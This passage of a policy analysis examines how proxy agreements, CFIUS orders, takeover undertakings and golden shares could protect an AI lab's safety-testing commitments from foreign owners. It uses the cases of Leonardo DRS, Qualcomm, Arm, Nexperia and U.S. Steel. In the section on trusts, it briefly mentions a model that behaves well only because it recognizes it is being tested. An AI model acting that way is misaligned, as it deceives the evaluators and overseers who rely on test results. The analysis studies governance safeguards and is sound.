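Suppose a foreign company owns a lab under these terms and wants to end the lab's six months of testing. It can't order the proxy holders to change the testing policy, but it can ask them in writing to sell the business to an American company, and they must cooperate. Once the sale closes, the new owner can elect its own board and drop the policy.

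The owner can also sell its shares without the proxy holders' help, but it has to tell DCSA before signing a sales agreement. If the buyer of all the shares isn't under FOCI, DCSA can end the proxy agreement, and it can refuse to do so only if national security requires the agreement to continue. A sale to an American buyer solves the problem for DCSA, but it also removes the only people who could have stopped the new owner from changing the testing policy.

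The owner could do similar damage by selling the lab's models and computers, which would leave the proxy holders in control of a company with a safety policy but no models to test. It could also merge the lab into another company with different policies. A trust meant to preserve safety commitments would therefore need to limit the reserved matters, for example by allowing a sale only to a buyer that accepted the same trust. Investors would probably pay less for shares they couldn't freely sell.

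The agreements are also temporary. DCSA's template agreement runs for five years, then stays in force for 30 days at a time while the parties negotiate a new one. After the five years, DCSA can end it for any reason. Renewal lets the government update the security terms, but it would give a lab's owner a regular chance to ask for weaker safety terms.

### BAE Systems and Leonardo DRS

BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British defense company BAE Systems, is among the largest suppliers to the Pentagon. It has long operated under a special security agreement, which allows its parent to be represented on the board. The parent's leaders have said they see the American company's financial results but not much of its technology. The parent is also restricted at home, because the British government holds a special share in it.

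Leonardo DRS, an American maker of military electronics, has the stricter kind of arrangement. The Italian defense company Leonardo owns about 71% of it, and the Italian state holds about 30% of Leonardo. Leonardo DRS's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a revised proxy agreement that the company signed with its owners and the Defense Department in March 2025.

The agreement requires five proxy holders, who make up a majority of the nine-member board. They vote Leonardo's shares by majority decision. They also nominate the other four directors, including the chief executive, from candidates proposed by Leonardo's American holding company. They can remove any of these four after consulting the holding company.

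Leonardo has more influence over the proxy holders than an owner would have under DCSA's template. The proxy holders serve staggered three-year terms, and when a term ends, the holding company can reappoint the proxy holder or choose a new one, subject to DCSA's approval. Three of the five terms end by March 31, 2028. DCSA would probably reject anyone with ties to Leonardo, but would have less reason to reject a qualified person who preferred higher profits to longer product testing.

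Leonardo also keeps some rights under a separate cooperation agreement, revised in June 2025. Its holding company must consent before Leonardo DRS issues any new class of shares, lists or delists its stock, changes its auditor, or makes major changes to its accounting policies. An investor with the same right to block new share classes at a lab could prevent the board from creating a special share to protect the lab's mission.

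The separation appears substantial in everyday business. In 2025 Leonardo DRS sold $29 million of goods and services to its owner's other companies and bought $7 million from them, compared with total orders of $4.2 billion. It still gets some shared services from Leonardo, under a plan that DCSA approved.

The proxy agreement ends automatically if Leonardo sells the business or its whole stake to an outsider. It can also end if Leonardo's stake falls below 50% and DCSA decides the company no longer needs protection from foreign influence. A new owner would therefore be free of the proxy holders, unless it was also foreign and had to accept a new agreement.

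### Why contractors comply

A contractor that breaks a proxy agreement can lose most of its business. In its annual report for 2025, Leonardo DRS says about 80% of its revenue came directly or indirectly from US government contracts. After a material breach, the Defense Department can cancel the company's classified contracts or transfer them to another contractor at the company's expense. It can also revoke the company's clearance and bar it from all federal contracts. An owner that overrode the proxy holders to get a more profitable policy could destroy the value of its own investment.

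This threat resembles the FCC's power to revoke a telecom license, because a defense contractor must satisfy DCSA every year to stay in business.

Government audits suggest that the threat secures compliance more than close supervision does. In 2005 GAO found that the agency then responsible, the Defense Security Service, didn't systematically collect and analyze information about contractors' foreign business dealings. Its field staff also lacked the training and research tools to understand complicated ownership structures. In 2018 GAO reported that the agency had been unable to review about 60% of cleared facilities in fiscal 2016. That figure covers all cleared facilities, and those under FOCI agreements get extra attention through their annual meetings. But the agency could easily have missed violations that companies didn't report.

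### Would a lab feel the same pressure?

A lab that sells mostly to the public and to private companies has much less to lose. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That would be a large contract for many defense suppliers, but Anthropic raised 150 times as much in its February 2026 funding round.

Suppose a lab gets 2% of its revenue from classified work, and its foreign owner expects that releasing models after less testing would raise total revenue by 5%. If the lab's proxy agreement required the tests, the owner would gain by giving up the classified work. Once the lab no longer needed a clearance, DCSA could end the agreement. Leonardo would have to give up most of Leonardo DRS's revenue to get out of its agreement in the same way.

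The comparison leaves out some of what a lab would lose by leaving. Banks and hospitals might trust a lab less after it lost its clearance, and an owner that expected military sales to grow might want the lab to keep it. A lab barred from all federal contracts would also lose its civilian government customers. But these losses are less certain than a defense contractor's, and the lab's owner could weigh them against billions of dollars of other business. CFIUS could make separation from the owner a condition of approving the takeover, and the obligation would then not depend on the lab's clearance. DCSA's template treats CFIUS conditions as separate from FOCI agreements.

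### Extending the rules to unclassified work

The Defense Department has proposed applying FOCI rules to many companies without clearances. Congress called for the change in a 2019 law, and the department published its proposed rule on May 7, 2026. DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026) estimates that the rule would affect tens of thousands of contractors that have never faced this scrutiny. The rule would cover defense contracts and subcontracts of more than $5 million, except those for commercial products and services. Companies don't have to comply unless the department adopts a final rule.

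A Defense Department proposal would require contractors to disclose their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them), report any foreign influence, and keep this information up to date, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *DoD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the proposal would also apply to lower-tier subcontractors, so a lab could be covered even if it sold its model to another contractor instead of the Pentagon.

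A lab would probably fall under the exception for commercial services if the Pentagon bought the same chatbot subscription that any company can buy, but it might not if it built a model specially for military planning. The 2019 law also lets a senior official apply the requirements to a commercial purchase that poses a security risk, for example because it involves sensitive data.

If the rule takes effect, the Pentagon may learn much more about the Gulf funds and other foreign investors in labs. It could also require measures to limit their influence over defense work. But the rule would cover far more companies than the 600 or so facilities under FOCI measures in 2022, and would add to the work of an agency that has struggled to inspect the companies it already supervises. The rule also wouldn't require a lab to test its public models.

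### Writing a safety duty into a trust

Trustees with security clearances have no duty to protect a lab's safety policy unless the trust agreement gives them one. American company law would allow such a duty. The Delaware voting trust statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the parties choose how long a trust lasts and include "any other lawful provisions" consistent with its purpose. A lab's shareholders could instruct the trustees to elect only directors who support outside testing and to vote against any merger that would end that testing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already elects directors, though it doesn't hold a foreign owner's shares.

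A lab's founders couldn't rely on the word "irrevocable" to keep their proxy votes after the shares were sold. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a 1997 agreement that gave three people an "irrevocable" proxy to vote all of a company's shares. The court held that the proxy didn't bind a later owner of the shares. The decision depended partly on the agreement's wording, so a proxy that clearly covered future owners might survive a sale.

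A voting trust might be more durable because the trustees hold legal title to the shares. A buyer that acquired only the owner's financial interest wouldn't automatically get the votes. This advantage would disappear if the agreement let the owner end the trust or force a sale of the company, as the government's arrangements generally do.

Someone would also need the right to enforce the duty. The foreign owner, as the trust's financial beneficiary, would be unlikely to sue trustees for allowing a profitable release. DCSA would have no reason to act if the lab had kept its secrets safe. The agreement could give an outside foundation the right to enforce the duty, along with access to the lab's test results and enough money for a lawsuit.

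Leonardo DRS's proxy holders include a retired Army general and a former White House homeland security adviser, whose experience suits a company that sells to the military. A lab's trustees would also need to judge whether a test could detect a model that behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested. The ban on previous ties to the company would exclude many of the researchers who knew the lab's models best. The trustees would therefore need independent technical staff to avoid relying on the lab's managers.

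## Semiconductors: blocked deals, takeover promises and state intervention

The Defense Department's agreements let a foreign owner buy a contractor and then limit what the owner can do with it. Governments have instead blocked takeovers of semiconductor companies, accepted binding promises from buyers, and intervened long after a sale to restrain an owner they no longer trusted. Chip companies are a useful comparison for AI labs because much of their value lies in research and know-how, which a new owner can neglect or take elsewhere.

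### How a president blocks a deal

When CFIUS can't resolve its concerns about a deal, the president can prohibit it by order. The president must first find that there is credible evidence of a threat to national security and that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, don't give adequate authority to address it. The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Takeover of Qualcomm Incorporated by Broadcom Limited*, from March 2018, briefly states both findings without setting out the evidence. It then prohibits the takeover and any "substantially equivalent" deal, so that the buyer can't restructure its bid to avoid the ban. If a deal has already closed, such an order gives the buyer a deadline to sell.

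In 2016, a Chinese investment fund offered about €670 million for Aixtron, a German maker of chip-production equipment. President Obama had no power over the sale of the German company itself, so his order that December blocked only the purchase of its American business. The fund dropped the whole bid within a week. A president could have similar leverage over the sale of a foreign AI lab with a research office in California.

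In September 2017 President Trump blocked the $1.3 billion sale of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, to Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm backed by Chinese government money. The companies had signed their agreement ten months earlier and filed with CFIUS three times. Because the deal had not closed, Canyon Bridge never controlled Lattice.

The president can also prohibit a deal long after the buyer has taken over. In April 2024 HieFo, a photonics company based in California, bought a digital chip business and its factory from EMCORE for $2.92 million (Cleary, *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership*, 2026). HieFo notified CFIUS only after the committee had found the deal through its own search for unreported transactions (ArentFox Schiff, *CFIUS Strikes Again*). On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to sell the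 business, citing Chinese control of HieFo (Arnold & Porter, *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business*, 2026). HieFo had 180 days to comply, unless CFIUS extended the deadline.

HieFo had owned the designs and employed the engineers for 20 months by the date of the order. A frontier lab can release several generations of models in that time. The case shows that CFIUS will pursue a deal with a very low price, but such a deal can escape its notice for a while. A foreign company that quietly bought a small team from a lab might have just as long to use the team's work before the government intervened.

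A prohibition isn't always permanent. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it with conditions that June.

### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

In the Aixtron, Lattice and EMCORE cases, officials worried mainly about who would get the technology. When Broadcom tried to buy Qualcomm, officials also worried about how Broadcom would run the company.

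Qualcomm, based in San Diego, designs chips for mobile phones and licenses its patents to other manufacturers. Broadcom, another chipmaker, was legally based in Singapore but run from San Jose. In November 2017 it made an unsolicited offer to buy Qualcomm, and Qualcomm's board rejected it. Broadcom then asked Qualcomm's shareholders to replace six of the 11 directors with its own nominees, who could approve the sale.

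On January 29, 2018, Qualcomm asked CFIUS to review Broadcom's attempt to replace its directors. CFIUS normally hears from both parties to a deal, but Qualcomm filed alone. On March 4, two days before the shareholder meeting, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the meeting by 30 days. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector*, the election would have given Broadcom a majority of the board. A lab's board could likewise file alone to oppose a hostile foreign bidder.

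The next day CFIUS explained its reasoning in the US Treasury Department's *Letter From Treasury Department To Broadcom And Qualcomm Regarding CFIUS* (2018). Qualcomm typically spent more on research and development than any other semiconductor company except Intel. This spending had made it a leader in 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, and given the United States strong influence over 5G technical standards. If Qualcomm fell behind, Huawei and other Chinese companies would probably try to take its place.

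CFIUS gave several reasons to expect cuts:

- Broadcom's own statements suggested that it planned a "private equity"-style approach, with less long-term investment and more attention to short-term profits.
- It had arranged $106 billion of loans for the purchase, and the debt would increase the pressure for quick profits.
- It had reduced research spending after earlier acquisitions.
- Its chief executive, Hock Tan, wanted to change Qualcomm's patent licensing, which paid for much of the research.

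In the letter, CFIUS also raised concerns about the Defense Department's reliance on Qualcomm for some classified work that no other company did, and about Broadcom's relationships with unnamed foreign companies. It kept a significant part of its explanation classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the research budget influenced the decision.

Broadcom (2018) tried to answer the public concerns on March 7 by pledging to maintain the resources Qualcomm devoted to 5G research and to create a $1.5 billion fund for training American engineers. Two days later Tan wrote to Congress that fears of a funding cut were "completely unfounded" and promised that Broadcom would not sell critical national security assets to foreign companies. CFIUS could have tried to put such pledges into a binding agreement, but the president blocked the deal within a week of the first pledge.

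Part of the reason for the hurry may be that Broadcom was moving its legal home to the United States, as it had promised when CFIUS objected to an earlier acquisition. CFIUS might have lost its authority over the bid once Broadcom became an American company. CFIUS had ordered Broadcom to give advance notice of any step in the move, and on March 11 it complained that Broadcom had violated that order. The president issued his order the next day. It disqualified all 15 candidates on Broadcom's proxy card and required both companies to certify every week that they were abandoning the deal. Broadcom withdrew its offer on March 14 and completed its move to the United States in April.

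### A research budget as a national security concern

The Broadcom letter is the nearest precedent for protecting a lab's safety policy from a new owner. CFIUS treated cuts to research as a possible security risk because of what the country would lose, without needing to accuse Broadcom of planning to copy Qualcomm's designs or give them to a foreign government. Companies are normally free to cut their research budgets, just as labs are normally free to shorten their testing.

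Suppose a foreign company with heavy debts bids for a lab whose researchers are the best at testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and the government relies on their results. CFIUS could argue that the buyer would cut this research and leave officials knowing less about dangerous models. It could support this with the kinds of evidence it used in 2018, such as the buyer's public statements, its loans and its record at companies it had already bought.

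Lawyers criticized this reasoning at the time. Freshfields' *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018) points out that an American private equity firm could have loaded Qualcomm with debt or changed its licensing without CFIUS having any say. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission, which was already examining the deal, was better placed to judge its effect on innovation. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom Qualcomm Fight* (2018) says there was a plausible argument that CFIUS had exceeded its authority, and notes that members of Congress had pressed it to intervene. Broadcom never took the question to court, so the precedent doesn't show whether a judge would accept what officials were willing to do.

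The precedent also fits some safety commitments much better than others. CFIUS wanted Qualcomm to keep spending on research so that the United States would stay ahead of China. Research on how to test models could fit that argument. A promise to delay a model's release by six months might not, because the delay could let Chinese labs catch up. A foreign buyer could even argue that releasing models sooner would strengthen American leadership.

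The larger difference is that the order protected Qualcomm only from Broadcom. It did not require Qualcomm to maintain its research budget. While fighting the bid in January 2018, Qualcomm (2018) had already promised shareholders that it would cut costs through a new $1 billion program. In April, a few weeks after the president's order, the company began cutting more than 1,500 jobs under that program, according to Fox Business' *Qualcomm to cut more than 1,500 jobs*.

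Qualcomm's reported research and development spending fell 4%, from $5.63 billion in fiscal 2018 to $5.40 billion in fiscal 2019. The drop was about 2% after adjusting for an extra week in fiscal 2018. Spending was rising again by the last quarter of fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2018 the company also committed $16 billion to buying back its shares, nearly three times its research spending that year.

Broadcom might have cut much more, so the order may well have protected Qualcomm's research. But Qualcomm could have halved its research budget the following year without violating the order. The threat of a takeover may also have encouraged the cost-cutting program, since Qualcomm needed to persuade shareholders that they would do better under the existing board. A lab's directors might likewise promise higher profits to defeat a hostile bid, and shorten the lab's testing themselves.

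### SoftBank's promises about Arm

Britain used binding promises when the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm for about £24 billion in 2016. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs the processors in most of the world's smartphones. SoftBank gave what British takeover rules call post-offer undertakings, which are voluntary but binding once given, as Oxford Law Blogs (2016) explains.

Britain had introduced these undertakings at the start of 2015 after problems with buyers' looser promises. When the American food company Kraft took over Cadbury in 2010, it broke a promise to keep a factory open, and about 400 people lost their jobs. In 2014, during its failed bid for AstraZeneca, the drugmaker Pfizer vaguely promised a long-term commitment to Britain. Its chief executive then admitted to members of Parliament that there would be job cuts, according to Fortune (2016).

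The Takeover Panel, which supervises takeovers of British public companies, enforces the undertakings and can ask a court to order a buyer to comply. According to HSF Kramer (2017), whose lawyers advised the panel on the Arm deal, undertakings have to be specific and objective. SoftBank's covered the five years after the sale closed on September 5, 2016:

| Subject | What SoftBank promised |
|---|---|
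| Staff in Britain | At least double the number by the end of the five years |
| Staff elsewhere | Increase the number by the end of the five years |
| Headquarters | Keep it in Cambridge for five years |
| Type of staff | Keep the share in technical jobs in line with Arm's past |

SoftBank made these promises without conditions or qualifications, according to Conventus Law (2016), so it couldn't blame a bad market for breaking them. The target came to 3,498 employees in Britain by autumn 2021, according to City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*. The promise about technical jobs stopped SoftBank from reaching that number by hiring cheap, unskilled staff.

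SoftBank reported on its progress every year, but the rules gave it some leeway in whom it counted. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* notes that SoftBank could count employees who had moved from SoftBank to Arm. According to Lombers's *Committed to the deal*, it could also count those who joined when Arm bought Allinea, a British software company. These people worked for Arm in Britain, but many would have had jobs there anyway.

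SoftBank seems to have met the target. News reports in early 2022 put Arm's British workforce at about 3,500, and the headquarters was still in Cambridge. But SoftBank had wanted to expand Arm from the start, so for much of the period the promise required little beyond what it already planned to do. A lab's new owner may want to shorten testing from the first day, which would make a promise to maintain it much harder to keep.

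In March 2022, six months after the undertakings expired, Arm announced that it might cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. The end of the undertakings may not have been the main reason, since a planned sale of Arm to Nvidia had collapsed the month before and Arm was preparing to sell shares to the public. But if Arm had made large cuts in Britain a year earlier, SoftBank would probably have missed its target.

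The undertakings also left SoftBank free to make other important changes. In 2018 Arm sold 51% of its Chinese business to a group of investors, which did not affect British jobs or the Cambridge headquarters. Arm (2016) had announced that the takeover would not change its "partnership business model", under which it sold designs to many chipmakers and didn't compete with them. SoftBank did not make this a binding undertaking, and in 2025 Arm's chief executive said that the company was investing in chips of its own.

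A buyer of a lab could give similar undertakings, such as a promise to employ at least 200 people on safety testing for five years. But it could meet that promise by giving existing engineers new job titles, much as SoftBank could count people who already worked in Britain. Five years is also a short time for a commitment meant to cover models far more capable than today's.

British takeover rules would not have helped DeepMind in 2014. Post-offer undertakings did not exist yet, and the Takeover Panel mainly supervises takeovers of public companies, while DeepMind was private. Even after the Arm deal, HSF Kramer expected buyers to use these undertakings rarely.

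### Newport Wafer Fab: undoing a completed sale

Britain had no promises to enforce when Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, took over the country's largest chip factory. In July 2021 Nexperia raised its stake in the factory, Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales, from 14% to 100%. Britain's new investment review law took effect in January 2022 and let ministers examine recent deals retroactively. In November 2022 the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory.

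Ministers were worried that Nexperia might restart the factory's earlier work on compound semiconductors, advanced chips made from materials other than silicon alone, and take the knowledge abroad. They also thought the site could give Nexperia access to experts at nearby companies. Nexperia objected that it had saved a struggling business and that the order put more than 500 jobs at risk.

The American company Vishay agreed to buy the factory for $177 million in November 2023, and the sale closed in March 2024, after Nexperia had owned all of it for 32 months. The government succeeded in changing the owner, and the factory stayed open, but for most of that time its staff didn't know who would employ them. At a frontier AI lab, many researchers would leave during such a wait, since rival labs would be eager to hire them. The lab might still have its safety policy but have lost the people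 who carried it out.

### Nexperia: restraining an owner already in place

Nexperia itself became the subject of a much larger dispute in 2025. The company makes simple chips in huge numbers, and carmakers around the world depend on them. Wingtech had controlled Nexperia since 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was Nexperia's chief executive.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods, which the government had never used in this way. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions if they threatened production or know-how in Europe. The next day the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Zhang at the request of Nexperia's European managers. It soon appointed a director with a deciding vote and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia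 under a custodian.

The court based its decision on Zhang's conduct. The managers said Zhang had made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a Chinese factory he also controlled, and had tried to remove executives who objected. The court saw good reason to doubt that Nexperia was soundly managed. Delaware has no close equivalent to this procedure, so the managers of a lab incorporated there couldn't easily get a court to suspend an owner's chief executive in a day.

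China responded within days. On October 4 its commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese business from exporting certain products. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. In November China started allowing exports for civilian use, and the Dutch minister suspended the order, but the court's measures stayed in place.

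Nexperia has since split in practice. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, while the court's officials oversee the rest. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the capacity it lost, and the Chinese business has found other sources of wafers.

Each side has also sued the other. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan in damages in China, where a court froze Nexperia's stakes, worth about 2.14 billion yuan, in five subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Nexperia accuses Wingtech and three other defendants of building a competing supply chain in China and is seeking $2 billion from them, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

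On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in China. Wingtech says most violations carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. It plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court's officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia, but the officials deny preparing to sell a majority.

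Wingtech's shares fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, though the dispute may not explain the whole fall. That loss might discourage other owners from provoking a government, but Wingtech has not yet accepted the court's authority.

The Dutch measures worked best on people and property in Europe. Moving a chip factory takes years, but a foreign owner may need only hours to copy a lab's weights to servers in its own country. After that, a court could appoint new directors for the lab but couldn't stop the owner from using the copy.

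### What each approach did for the company's conduct

| Approach | Company | When the government acted | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Qualcomm | Before the takeover | Kept Broadcom out, but set no rules for Qualcomm's research |
| Bind | Arm | During the takeover | Set targets for staff and headquarters for five years |
| Undo the sale | Newport Wafer Fab | 16 months after the takeover | Changed the owner, but did not bind the next one to a plan |
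| Restrain the owner | Nexperia | About six years after the takeover | Put new people in charge in Europe, but lost control of the Chinese business |

Blocking a deal is the safest way to stop a buyer from stealing a lab's weights, because the buyer never gains access to the lab. It does much less to protect a testing policy that the existing managers may also want to weaken. Binding promises suit that problem better because they commit the owner to actions that inspectors can count. But officials have to know before the sale which conduct they want to protect, and the promises expire on a fixed date.

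Intervention is more flexible. The Dutch court could respond to conduct that nobody had foreseen in 2019, and it keeps adding measures as the dispute changes. At a lab, a court could appoint a director to keep a testing program running after the owner had ordered managers to close it. Governments can also gain influence by becoming shareholders, as the United States did at Intel in 2025. But late intervention gives the owner time to move assets, and the owner's home government may retaliate against companies that had no part in the dispute.

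A government also has the most bargaining power before a sale closes. SoftBank announced its undertakings on July 18, 2016, when it wanted political support. Britain had voted to leave the European Union less than a month earlier, and Theresa May had been prime minister for five days. The Dutch government lacked this advantage in 2025 because Wingtech already owned Nexperia and China could cut off its chips. In July 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reported that the Chinese and Dutch governments had agreed to help the companies settle their dispute through talks.

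## Golden shares: how a government veto works and when it fails

SoftBank's promises about Arm expired after five years, and the Dutch government acted against Nexperia's owner only after about six years. A golden share can avoid both problems by giving a government a veto that starts when a sale closes and need not expire. Britain introduced these shares in the 1980s to protect newly privatized companies from hostile foreign takeovers, as Cooley, Carone and Liu explain in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (2025). The United States got its first golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel.

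### What a golden share is

A golden share is a special share, usually the only one of its class, that lets its holder veto decisions listed in the company's charter. It carries little or no claim on profits, though it may come with a board seat. The holder can't use the veto to order the company to do anything.

Suppose a lab has a million ordinary shares and one golden share that carries a veto over any sale of the lab's models. Someone who bought all the ordinary shares could replace most or all of the board, but still couldn't sell the models without the golden shareholder's consent.

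| Arrangement | What the holder can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Golden share | Block listed decisions, whatever its economic stake | No power over anything off the list |
| Ordinary government stake | Vote in proportion to its shares and collect dividends | Other shareholders can outvote it |
| Founder's high-vote shares | Elect directors and carry shareholder votes | The extra votes often end when the founder sells |
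| Contract | Enforce the promises in it | Binds only the parties, and a court may award only money |

The US government's stake of about 10% in Intel could not by itself block a merger that the other shareholders supported. At Bumble, a dating app company, a share has ten votes if the founder or the investment firm Blackstone owns it and one vote otherwise, according to Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery. If the founder of a lab with this arrangement sold their shares, those shares would lose their extra votes just when the lab's safety commitments most needed protection.

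### Why the charter matters

A contract binds the people who sign it, so if a lab's founders agree to keep a testing program and then sell their shares, the buyer isn't bound by that agreement. A contract that the lab itself signs does survive the sale, because the lab is still the same legal entity. But the new owner may decide that breaking the contract is worth paying the damages.

A company's charter still binds it and its shareholders after a change of owner. U.S. Steel's charter makes anything the company does without a required consent "null and void ab initio", meaning it never had legal effect. A bank would be reluctant to finance a merger that a court might later treat as void.

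Delaware law has traditionally allowed a charter to limit a board's power more than a contract can. Its corporation statute puts the board in charge of the business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. In 2024 Laster relied on this rule to strike down parts of a contract that let the founder of Moelis, an investment bank, approve or reject many board decisions in advance. In *Wagner v. BRP Group*, also from 2024, a judge rejected a founder's contractual right to approve major decisions about senior officers.

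This difference has since narrowed. In 2024 Delaware amended its law to let companies make such contracts with their shareholders. The state's Supreme Court then reversed the Moelis decision because the plaintiff had waited too long to sue, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). A government could therefore probably obtain a valid veto by contract today.

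The charter still has the advantage of being public. In another ruling, the Delaware Courts explain that a charter can't incorporate a private agreement by reference, because anyone must be able to find out what the charter allows. A lab's employees could read a list of vetoes in its charter and notice if the lab ignored one, but they might never see a national security agreement.

A charter veto needs careful drafting, because a company can sometimes get rid of a special share by merging into another company with a different charter. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company needed its preferred shareholders' consent for such a merger because their consent right covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". U.S. Steel's charter uses almost the same words.

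Even a well-drafted charter doesn't bind a buyer of the company's assets, so the government's veto has to cover the sale of important assets as well as the sale of the company.

### U.S. Steel: the block and the reversal

Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union objected, and so did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 election campaign. CFIUS found a national security risk, but its members disagreed about the remedy and referred the deal to President Biden, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law Review.

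Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on January 3, 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), reserved the president's authority to issue further orders about the companies. President Trump cited that standard clause in April when he told CFIUS to review the deal from the beginning. Cooley and colleagues note that no president had reopened a review that a predecessor had closed.

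On June 13 Trump affirmed Biden's finding that Nippon Steel might threaten national security, but added that a national security agreement could adequately reduce the risk. The new order, published in the Federal Register, keeps the ban in place unless the companies sign the agreement and keep complying with it. A breach could therefore bring back the ban on the whole purchase, a much greater threat than most CFIUS fines. The $14.1 billion deal closed on June 18.

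The order doesn't mention a golden share. The national security agreement, which is not public, required U.S. Steel to issue one, and the company's charter sets out the vetoes. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the list from the June 2025 charter:

| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Time limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Change or waive any part of its charter | Changes that the national security agreement provides for |
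| Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad | None |
| Reduce, waive or delay promised investments | Depends on the company getting permits |
| Close, idle or sell Granite City Works, a mill in Illinois | Ends June 18, 2027; excludes temporary idling and events beyond its control |
| Close, idle or sell any other production site | Ends June 18, 2035; same exclusions |
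| Reject the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Price its spot sales below 85% of a market index, averaged over six months | None |
| Take direct financial aid from Japan's government | Excludes commercial loans from state lenders and aid for research in Japan |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Ends June 18, 2030 |
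| Make material changes in where it buys raw materials and steel in the United States | Excludes changes meant to benefit the company or its customers |

The companies' summary also lists a veto over moving production or jobs out of the country. The promised investments total about $11 billion by 2028.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the golden share as perpetual, but some of its most important vetoes are temporary. After June 2035, U.S. Steel would no longer need consent under the golden share to close any of its mills, though it would still need consent to change its name. The national security agreement might still prevent some closures, because it requires the company to maintain American production capacity. A lab that wanted a lasting veto would need to check when each veto expires, as well as the share itself.

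### Who holds the veto

Under its charter, U.S. Steel needs written consent from Donald Trump or someone he designates while Trump is president. At any other time it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The wording gives the president's power only to Trump, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025), although the White House insisted that it belonged to "whoever the president is". The practical difference may be small, since the departments report to the president, as a former CFIUS official told S&P Global.

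In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (November 2025), Trump wrote that he held the share. He designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes. The share also lets the government elect one director, and Trump chose David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Both men keep these roles as long as they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

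The charter bars certain people from acting as Trump's designee, including anyone affiliated with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace U.S. Steel's management. A similar clause in a lab's charter could exclude employees of rival labs or their investors, who might use the veto to hold the lab back.

### The Granite City mill

In early September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City that the mill would stop production in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to keep paying the 800 employees, although *Tools of Statecraft* describes them as about to lose their jobs. Lutnick learned of the plan, and The Wall Street Journal reported on September 19 that the administration had used the golden share to stop it.

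The Japan Times (2025) reported that an official confirmed this anonymously. U.S. Steel avoided the word "veto" in its statement, saying it was pleased to have "found a solution" and would keep sending steel slabs to the mill. The public evidence that the government used its veto is therefore good, but it doesn't show whether anyone formally asked for consent and was refused.

The mill stayed open, so the government reversed a decision the new owner's company had already announced. But the Granite City veto expires in June 2027, only 19 months after the planned shutdown. The company can then close the mill without the government's consent.

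### Britain's special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce

Britain's defense industry has a much longer record with golden shares. In 1985 the government was selling its remaining shares in British Aerospace, now part of BAE Systems. The company's articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter, capped foreign shareholders' combined votes at 15% and required every director to be a British citizen. Ministers kept a special share to stop the company from changing these rules without permission, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament.

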